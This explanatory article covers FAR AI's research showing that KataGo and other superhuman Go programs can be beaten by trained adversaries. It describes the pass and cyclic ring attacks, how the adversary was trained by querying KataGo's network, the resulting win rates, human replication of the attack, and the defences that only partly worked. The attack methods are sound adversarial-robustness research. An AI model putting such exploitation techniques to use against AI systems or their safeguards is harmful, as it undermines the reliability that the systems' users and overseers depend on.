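# The debate over FAR AI's finding that superhuman Go programs can be beaten

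## What FAR AI found

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and it plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at FAR AI (a non-profit that works on AI safety), MIT and the University of California, Berkeley trained a second program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though a beginner can beat the second program. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the attack from the second program's games and used it without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports the full result. Go players and AI researchers have disagreed ever since about what the result means, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly how the attack works.

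### Go and how KataGo plays it

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board.

A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but cannot fill either one first, because the stone played there would have no liberties and the group would still have one in the other eye. A dead group cannot escape capture however well its owner plays. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever holds more of the board wins. White gets extra points for moving second, 6.5 in these experiments.

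KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's plain-language account, compare the two to a human player's intuition and the simulation a player does in the head. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search then explores sequences of moves, adding one new position at a time. At each step along a sequence it follows the move with the highest value of

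V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated result over the positions already examined after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined from the current point onward, n is the number examined after the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule with the signs reversed. KataGo then usually plays the move the search has examined most.

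The number of positions the program examines before each move is called the number of visits, and more visits make the program stronger. But even a long search stops well before the end of most games, so V depends largely on the network's estimates. If the network misjudges some kind of position, the search can correct this only if it reaches the moves that reveal the mistake on the board.

The network learns by self-play, in games against copies of itself. Training adjusts it to match the moves the search selected and to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

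Without search, the KataGo network the team attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional. The team estimated that the network surpasses the best humans with around 128 visits of search. They based this estimate on a chain of results between programs, not on matches with top professionals, but the main tests used 4,096 visits or more, which leaves a wide margin for error.

### Training the adversary

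In this line of research, an adversary is a program trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The team kept most of KataGo's training method but had their adversary play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games.

They also changed the search so that when the adversary looked ahead to KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's own network. This required giving KataGo a position and getting a move back, which anyone can do with a publicly available Go program, but it did not require access to the network's internal numbers. In the games themselves, the adversary could play only legal moves.

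The adversary predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network without search, so it tended to underestimate KataGo when KataGo was searching. In an early test, the team tried a version that ran KataGo's search inside the adversary's. It won all 90 games at each setting tested, up to 128 visits for KataGo, but going further would have taken too much computation.

A new program that plays KataGo at full strength loses and learns little. The team therefore trained its adversary against an early, weak KataGo network first, then against ten stronger ones. After that, they raised KataGo's number of visits in steps, up to 131,072. The adversary moved on to a harder opponent once it won more than half its games, or more than three-quarters in the later stages. All these opponents had a patch against the pass attack, which tricks KataGo into ending the game too early under computer scoring rules,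 because the team's first adversary had won that way.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing time on a single V100, a graphics chip common in AI research. That is at most 14% of the time used to train KataGo, which was at least 15,881 days. The adversary played only about 2% as many games (about one million, compared with KataGo's 57 million), but the late games took a lot of computation because KataGo had to search thousands of positions before each of its moves. The adversary's network was tiny and needed about a fiftieth as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's.

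The team traced how the winning method developed by looking through sample games from across the training run. The earliest wins followed no pattern a human could describe. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was leading KataGo to build huge groups with few liberties and many loose stones scattered around them. This worked against KataGo's network without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps on, most of the attacks involved rings. The adversary began to beat KataGo with search consistently only towards 500 million steps. By then, KataGo's decisive mistake came longer before the capture and was harder for a search to find.

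### The cyclic attack

The target is a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring. Such groups are rare in ordinary play. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds the small group, which is then dead by normal standards, but KataGo's surrounding stones now form a ring.

The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it with enemy stones on both sides and no connection to KataGo's other groups. KataGo can often still save the ring at this point by capturing some of the surrounding stones or breaking through to a friendly group, but it plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. The adversary fills the remaining liberties and captures the ring, which is big enough to overturn a very large deficit.

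*Game analysis*, a page on the team's website, follows one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group of four stones, which would normally be considered dead, in one quarter of the board. It played most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine, who analysed the game, suspected that this later helped the adversary, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could ignore moves there.

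At move 74 the adversary began using the "dead" stones to help surround a KataGo group in the top left that formed a closed loop, and it tightened the encirclement over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the group and won easily. Pelrine thought even someone with a few months' experience might have found the rescuing move. KataGo missed it and lost by 83.5 points after 298 moves.

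In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its own chances stayed above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swung up and down first. In one game, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, it dropped from 91% on move 248 to below 1% on move 250, then returned to above 99% on move 254. It fell, rose and fell again before the adversary captured the ring on move 273. A search that can barely look far enough ahead to see the capture would produce swings like these, because it would find the loss on one turn and miss it on the next.

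### How often it worked

The published win rates differ because the team kept training the adversary and tested it against several settings of KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the results below. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the team's website, has the figures for the final adversary.

| KataGo setting | Adversary's win rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, 2,048 visits | 72.6% (398 of 548 games) | Preprint, second version |
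| Unpatched, 2,048 visits | 77.6% (500 games) | Preprint, second version |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 94%, after 8% of KataGo's training compute | Gleave and colleagues, opening summary |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 95.7%, after 14% of KataGo's training compute | *Cyclic attack*; rounded to 96% by Gleave and colleagues |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 97.3% (973 of 1,000 games) | *Cyclic attack* |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 72% | *Cyclic attack* |

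People usually quote the last two rows. The 97.3% is the source of the "more than 97%" in the abstract of Wang and colleagues, and it is a solid number because it comes from a thousand games. The 72% is less precise. When it first appeared, in the preprint's second version, it was based on 25 games, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a half to nearly nine-tenths. That is still remarkable against an opponent that examines some 17,000 times as many positions per move. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move on a high-end home computer.

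More search helps KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits and returned to the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But the adversary had adapted to stronger searches during training. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when an earlier adversary played KataGo at 1,600 visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

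When the team tried the adversary on smaller boards, it built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

The adversary also beat programs it had not trained against, though much less often. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Thirteen wins are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Still, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best humans would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs, and the adversary is far weaker than the best humans.

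The adversary is hardly better than a beginner. *Human games*, also on the team's website, records that Tony Wang, a co-author and a Go novice, beat it convincingly, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The adversary chose its moves on the assumption that Wang would reply as KataGo does, but the team doubted that this mattered much, because it did poorly even against KataGo networks other than the ones it had trained on. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The adversary therefore beats KataGo but loses to Wang, even though KataGo beats Wang and everyone else who plays a normal game against it.

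### From preprint to publication

The first preprint came out in November 2022 and contained only the pass attack. In a workshop paper on that attack, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a win rate above 99% against KataGo without search and above 80% at a near-superhuman setting. The abstract for another workshop, under the same title, gives a win rate above 50% for the near-superhuman setting.

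The cyclic attack followed within weeks. By mid-December, David Wu, who leads the KataGo project, was adding ring positions to the program's training games. The preprint's second version introduced the new adversary, and the third added the longer-trained one and Pelrine's games.

Most people outside the field heard of the work in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Pelrine had beaten a top Go program. The article also linked the flaw to a weakness in most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT. In South Korea, Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* presented the win as the first human victory over a Go AI since the South Korean player Lee Sedol won a single game in his 2016 match loss to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The peer-reviewed paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023.

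## Go players: were the wins real?

Go players commonly thought that KataGo had not really lost to the pass attack of November 2022. The cyclic attack changed many of their minds a few weeks later. Players then argued about who deserved credit for the wins and whether to keep calling KataGo superhuman.

### The pass attack and the scoring dispute

FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a page on the team's website, describes how the first adversary won. The adversary walls off one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

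The winner now depends on how one counts. The researchers used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard ruleset for games between programs. A computer can apply these rules without judging whether any stone is dead. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in an area that borders only their stones. Empty areas that border both colours count for nobody. Human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they play on until the answer is clear.

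A member of the Online Go Server's forum, where people play each other and programs, posted a game that stopped after about 150 moves, with KataGo playing White. In a similar position with round numbers, Black, the adversary, might have 75 stones on the board and White 74. Black uses 45 stones to hold a corner with 30 empty points. The other 30 stones are scattered through White's area among 182 empty points.

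| | Tromp-Taylor rules | Human rules (Chinese style) |
|---|---|---|
| Black's stones | 75 | 45 |
| Black's empty points | 30 | 30 |
| White's stones | 74 | 74 |
| White's empty points | 0 | 212 |
| White's extra points for moving second | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Result | Black wins by 24.5 | White wins by 217.5 |

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, White's 182 empty points score nothing because they also border Black's stray stones. The two sides have almost the same number of stones, so the small corner decides the game. Under human rules, the players remove the 30 stray stones, and White gets the points they occupied as well as the 182 around them.

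The forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022) began with a worry that people would use the trick to get easy wins against the site's programs. Other members soon pointed out that the site does not offer Tromp-Taylor rules, and that KataGo won the example game under the site's own scoring. One wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". The same member thought it would be easy to make KataGo capture every dead stone before passing, but that it would then be tedious to play against. A former moderator recalled a cheat who had used several accounts to provoke another program into passing too early. Some members were disappointed because they had hoped for an attack that made KataGo play badly.

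Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised the same objection and debated it in more detail. One counted KataGo's behaviour as a success because it had done what human players want instead of playing for points under an artificial rule. A member of the research team replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its network receives the ruleset as part of its input, and the team had switched off an option that makes KataGo pass sooner to suit human opponents.

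KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, except that players did not have to capture dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory, where the surrounding stones would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. One critic argued that this exception explained the whole result, saying that KataGo had learned it could leave dead stones alone and the researchers had then scored its games without the exception. The critic later looked up the definition of "pass-alive" and withdrew the claim. KataGo's surrounding stones in the published games were not pass-alive, so KataGo would have lost under its training rules too.

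The objection about search held up better. The pass attack wins almost every game against KataGo without search. According to FAR AI, a version that predicts KataGo's replies exactly still wins 87.8% when KataGo uses 8 visits, but the attack fails with much more search than that. The first preprint's abstract had reported a win rate above 80% at 64 visits, but a LessWrong commenter relayed that David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, could not get the program to make the losing passes with even a tiny search. Once KataGo checks what happens if both sides pass, it finds that it loses and plays on. The team agreed that more search solved the problem, but maintained that it had found a real error in the network. Both points are correct, but few people who use KataGo would encounter the error, because they normally run it with far more visits.

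### The cyclic attack changes minds

The cyclic attack avoided the scoring problem, because capturing a large ring of stones counts under any rules. Letting the programs search more did not eliminate the weakness.

Members of the Online Go Server forum began trying the method by hand. One reduced it to a short recipe. Another got KataGo to give up a large group but still lost the game, because the group was not big enough to decide it. A third post, "I did it!", included the record of a win under Japanese rules, which human players use. In that game KataGo searched only about 50 positions per move, well below the 128 or so at which the research team considers it superhuman. The win showed that a person could carry out the trick, though not yet against KataGo at full strength.

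One member in the same thread thought the authors had mostly deserved the harsh criticism of their first version, but called the new one "a redemption story". Opinion on LessWrong also became more favorable. A commenter there wrote that KataGo now made a very serious blunder on the board, which addressed the complaint that the earlier wins relied on a technicality.

### Pelrine's games and the press

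Kellin Pelrine's unaided games were a much harder test. *Human games* lists his results against several programs:

| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005, with a nine-stone head start | Won the published game |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

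JBXKata005, a program on another Go server, KGS, ran a customised version of KataGo. It held the server's top rank, 9 dan, and was the strongest program available to play there at the time. Pelrine captured a ring even in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. In the handicap game, it started with nine stones on the board, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. The team published single wins at 100,000 visits as examples, so these games do not establish a win rate at that setting.

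The press often confused Pelrine's wins against JBXKata005 with his win against KataGo. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he had defeated "the KataGo system" in 14 of 15 games, but those games were against JBXKata005. His win against KataGo at 100,000 visits was separate. The Financial Times, which broke the story, wrote of a "top-ranked AI system", and Go players had to work out which one. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, RobertJasiek asked whether the loser was KataGo. Another member thought so, and guessed that the copies running on KGS did not yet have Wu's latest training against the attack. The confusion makes little difference to the finding, since JBXKata005 was built on KataGo and KataGo itself lost to the same method.

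The Financial Times also called the flaw "previously unknown", but Wu wrote in the same thread that people had first noticed the weakness with rings in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had tested other Go programs for it then. Two months before the newspaper story, a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, had reported a win with the method on the Online Go Server. The new part was a reliable way to steer a whole game into such a position against a strong program.

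### Who deserves the credit?

Pelrine chose every move himself, but he used a strategy that a program had discovered. In February 2023 a LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, presented his wins as strong human players beating the strongest programs. A commenter found this misleading, arguing that humans could carry out the strategy but a program had needed a costly training run to find it.

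The post's author replied with a comparison to chess. A challenger due to play Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a crushing answer to one of his favourite openings, the challenger would play it. Nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, or credit the win to a friend who had found the move or to the writer of an opening book. The author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents do not, and that a win counts wherever the knowledge came from.

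The commenter answered that the comparison leaves out the adversary's unlimited access to KataGo's own network. To match that, the challenger would need to query a simulator of Carlsen millions of times. The commenter thought it was borderline whether the challenger would then really be the one beating Carlsen.

Both of them have a point. The computer and the researchers who trained it deserve most of the credit for the discovery, but Pelrine deserves the credit for his wins, which took more than memory. The team stressed in the same discussion that, unlike some earlier tricks against Go programs, the attack does not replay a fixed sequence of moves. Pelrine had to build the ring from scratch each time and judge when he could safely ignore KataGo's threats. The post's author warned readers that they probably could not repeat the wins themselves, since Pelrine's level in Go is roughly that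 of an international master in chess.

The chess comparison also fails after the first game, because Carlsen would find the weakness in his opening and avoid it the next day. JBXKata005 did not learn between games, so Pelrine could use the same idea against it fifteen times. This kind of preparation is therefore worth far more against a fixed program than against a person.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

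In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional who ranks first in the world, beat KataGo in a very different way, winning 2–1 over three games in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, which the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, valued at about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns.

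Shin lost the first game. The same newspaper's report on it, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), quotes him as saying that KataGo's opening had made all his preparation useless within two moves. A slight mistake at move 90 then forced him to attack a group in the centre, and the attack failed. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

In those two games, Shin planned to protect his head start. In the second he chose a long, well-known opening sequence, the "flying dagger" named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, because it fills a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. In 2023, FAR AI's team had mentioned this sequence as a former weakness of Go programs that developers had already fixed. In the third game Shin avoided fighting, turned a strong position in the centre into territory and recounted the score as he went, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*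 (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha.

This is nearly the reverse of a cyclic attack, which gives KataGo most of the board and relies on one huge capture. Neither Guancha nor Yangcheng Evening News, in its report on the second game, mentions the attack, whether as something Shin tried or the rules barred. *申真谞赢了AI，但这场“人机大战”的争议比胜负更精彩*, an article about the controversy over the match from the Shanghai outlet Shangguan News (2026), doesn't mention it either. The complaints it reports are that the organisers had not used KataGo's strongest version or settings, and that the 20-second limit may have left the program too little time to search.

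Some coverage of the match also left out Pelrine. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so without a handicap more than three years earlier. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, the South Korean journalist Cheon (2026) more carefully described Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

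### Ke Jie and the word "superhuman"

A month later, the Chinese professional Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. Ke had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and once called it flawless. The Chinese business outlet Sanyan Caijing (2026) reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that, according to Ke, researchers had first beaten a top program with a very weak one, then found that humans could beat it too. He said the human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and it slowly gets worn down. Ke called this exploiting a bug rather than winning on strength, and said it worked even when the human gave the program nine stones.

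The report does not mention FAR AI or rings of stones, but its description closely fits the cyclic attack. The nine-stone figure is also credible, since Pelrine had won at that handicap against JBXKata005. FAR AI's team reported in 2023 that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have done the same against several versions of KataGo. Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the trick. That is untested but plausible, because Wu found that three other programs built on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, misjudged rings in the same way.

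Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo, while Pelrine, a far weaker player, could give a KataGo-based program a nine-stone head start and still win. Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on the definition. Shin's match supports the claim if "superhuman" means stronger than the best human in ordinary play, since the world's top player began well ahead against a program on a short clock and still lost one game in three. The LessWrong post used a stricter definition, which excludes any program that strong humans can reliably beat. KataGo did not meet that definition in early 2023.

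The post's author originally wrote that Go was no longer "solved", and changed the title after readers objected. A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for full-size Go. A program can be much better than any human and still be far from perfect.

Players and programs do not fall into a single order of strength. Go rankings often use the Elo system, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. The research team pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245 and rank among the world's best 250 players. By the same calculation, the adversary should be at least that good because it won 3.5% of its games against the superhuman ELF OpenGo, yet it loses to a novice.

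## Does the failure show that the network does not understand Go?

KataGo judges most positions better than any human, but it loses surrounded rings that a fairly inexperienced player might save. Some critics took this as evidence that neural networks do not really understand what they do. David Wu thought the program had learned a way of counting that works almost everywhere in Go but fails on rings. Later attempts to fix the weakness tested both ideas.

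### Marcus's argument

The scientist and AI sceptic Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, a blog post from February 2023, wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied on a huge amount of data. His argument concerns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that understands a subject can apply its knowledge to unfamiliar situations. (Marcus assumes this without stating it.)
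2. A top Go program trained on an immense number of games lost 14 out of 15 to an amateur who played in an unfamiliar way.
3. Driverless cars and chatbots, which also use deep learning, make strange mistakes in unusual situations too.
4. So deep learning does not guarantee conceptual depth, and we can never be sure that such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-authored the Go research, drew a more limited lesson. He told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". This criticism concerns how people judge machines and does not depend on any theory about what neural networks can learn.

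Marcus's post gives much better support for the claim that KataGo lacks a concept novices have than for the claim that deep learning has no conceptual depth. The lost games are direct evidence that KataGo lacks the concept, but a mistake about one rare shape in one game reveals little about everything else that neural networks learn.

Even the narrow claim needs qualification, because novices do not start out with the concept either. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of the "two-headed dragon", a looped group whose two eyes both look false. Players usually treat an eye as false, and therefore useless, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a two-headed dragon, both eyes work anyway and the group lives, which confuses many people at first. People usually grasp the idea quickly once someone explains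 it, but a network seems to need a great many examples.

### Counting around a ring

Wu gave his explanation in February 2023, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's original design is a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu compared this to the game of telephone. To count a long group's liberties, the network could take the count from one side of a stone, add that stone's own liberties and pass the total to the other side. This works for a group that forms a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the network can keep passing the total around and count the same liberties again.

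Suppose, for example, that a square ring has four stones to a side, making 12 stones in all, and that each stone has one liberty of its own. The correct total is then 12. At each step, every stone passes its running count to the next stone in both directions, and its estimate is its own liberty plus the counts it has received from both sides. After k steps, the estimate at each stone in the ring is 1 + 2k. The table compares this with the estimate at the sixth stone in an open chain of 12.

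| Steps | Stone in an open chain | Stone in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 |

The chain's count stops at 12 because no more messages arrive from its ends. The ring has no ends, so its count keeps rising with every layer of the network. KataGo also pools information from the whole board, but a pooled total would not show which liberties the network had already counted.

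According to Wu, small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and every game contains some around single-point eyes. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. Self-play therefore did little to train the network in a more complicated method.

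His best evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the error went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. This answered an objection from the post's author, who had noted that KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu also reported that KataGo's judgement of rings had changed dramatically after two months of training in which a few tenths of a percent of games began with rings on the board. He said he was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

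Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal activity and found evidence consistent with this. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate streams of numbers within the network) differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the network responds to whether a ring is closed, but the experiment does not show that it counts anything twice.

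The simplest version of Wu's explanation also has a problem. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, notes that KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, so it should not need to work them out. In the comments on that study, Wu argued that strong play depends on a fuzzier quantity, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent must first play a protective move elsewhere. KataGo's input does not include this move count.

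Wu suspected that the network overcounts eyes in the same way, and he recommended that researchers study eyes first. In the training data, a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it. If the network counted one eye twice as information about it passed around the ring, it would be practically certain that the group was safe. That would explain KataGo's 99% confidence in lost games better than a wrong liberty count would, since even a group with many liberties can die.

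### Did KataGo learn an unnatural concept?

Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also argued about what the failure means for the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any learner will arrive at them. Go seemed a good place to find such concepts because it has simple rules and few basic ideas. The post's author had been certain that programs like KataGo would reliably learn what liberties and living groups are, and took their failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

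One commenter called the failure "a pretty big strike", arguing that if liberties were a natural concept, a network should not settle on an approximation that works in ordinary play but that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Another thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and needed more robust training, but later became less sure.

A third commenter had the opposite intuition and saw the attack itself as a kind of natural abstraction over KataGo's errors. The post's author suggested that this might make sense because people can describe the attack in ordinary Go terms, such as living groups and races to capture. The adversary could instead have won through a long series of odd moves with no recognisable strategy.

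Wu suggested that there are two simple concepts of a liberty count:

- **A set:** the number of different empty points next to the group.
- **A running sum:** the empty points next to one stone, plus the same sum for each neighbouring stone of its colour, without turning back. The sum includes a deduction for empty points that the group touches from several sides.

The set is mathematically neater, but computing it requires a record of the points already counted. The running sum needs no such record and is correct for almost every group in normal play. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a map of connections without marking the places it has visited. Wu thought KataGo had probably learned something like the running sum, though he said he had no direct confirmation.

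If he is right, the strong version of the hypothesis is probably false, because a learner can learn whichever concept is easiest to compute from its data. A weaker version could still be true, in which learners converge once their data includes enough cases that distinguish the rival concepts. The later experiments are relevant to the weaker version because KataGo had many more rings to learn from.

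### Three attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Several of them had worked on the original attack.

The first defence was to train KataGo on ring positions, which Wu had been doing since December 2022. At first 0.08% of self-play games began from these positions, rising later to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The team later trained new adversaries against KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024.

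For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds of training. In each round, it trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official project.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information directly with any other. The team trained it from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the team's website, puts it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

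*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the full version of the paper, lists how often the adversaries won. The adversaries used 600 visits throughout, and a dash marks a setting the paper does not list.

| Program attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
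| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" version | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic adversary | 2.5% | – | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | – | – | 78% |

The team trained different adversaries for December 2023 and May 2024, so the figures for those dates do not show that KataGo got worse. The defences did make attacks harder. The "atari" adversary, named after its habit of leaving stones one move from capture, nearly always lost once KataGo had 4,096 visits, whereas undefended KataGo had lost 97% of games to the original adversary at that setting. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play. The original version beat the defended one in 66% of ordinary games when both had 4,096 visits.

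These results support the narrow claim. After nine rounds KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but lost to new ones that built slightly different rings. For example, the final adversary tended to use a very small group inside the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring but not the general idea.

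The full paper sets a standard called human robustness, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over from it for some moves and consistently get a much better result on purpose. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person does not have to predict the program's mistakes. None of the defended programs met the standard.

The words "on purpose" are there because a beginner can resist the attack by accident, so resistance is not always a sign of understanding. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but leaves the adversary nothing to use later. They lose this protection once they learn to leave dead stones alone.

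### Is the type of network to blame?

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against part of Wu's explanation. The transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet it misjudges rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They suspected self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that would expose its mistakes.

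Another experiment suggests that the network's design still matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that also contained transformer layers. Both learned from the same million human games, then played the cyclic adversary from 24 openings with a ring already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its 720 games, and the hybrid lost 23.91% of the same number.

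The hybrid was still far from reliable. The team also had each network predict who would end up owning the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that always predicted 0 (undecided) would have an error of 1.

Neither of these networks learned from self-play, so the weakness can arise without it. Large rings are rare in human games too, and a shortage of examples would explain the failures of all these programs. Wu blamed both a shortage of data and the limits of convolutional networks. The shortage looks more important, and the type of network probably affects how much the shortage weakens a program.

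### Can training find all the flaws?

The gift attack was new and did not involve rings. The team found it by restarting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Even without the rule, KataGo would gain nothing from giving away the stones.

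Wu described this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why more search fixes it more easily than it fixes mistakes about rings. He found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the gift is usually harmless. He therefore guessed that the network had overgeneralised from them, again relying on a rule of thumb that nearly always works but fails in rare cases.

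Soon after the cyclic attack appeared, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, apparently Wu, asked whether such flaws would ever run out. Networks that classify images can learn to resist particular patterns of misleading noise and still be fooled by slightly different ones. But the flaws found in Go programs had so far fit clear categories, such as passing too early and misjudging rings. The poster suggested that a network might learn to correct these one at a time, until search could deal with the small errors that remained.

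The gift attack fits that hope quite well, but rings have turned out to be a very large category. Wu later pointed out that they vary in size, in their kinds of eyes, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each nearby group has. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

In the *Go Magic* interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because some configuration will always be missing from the training data. According to *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's website, work on blind spots continued through 2025.

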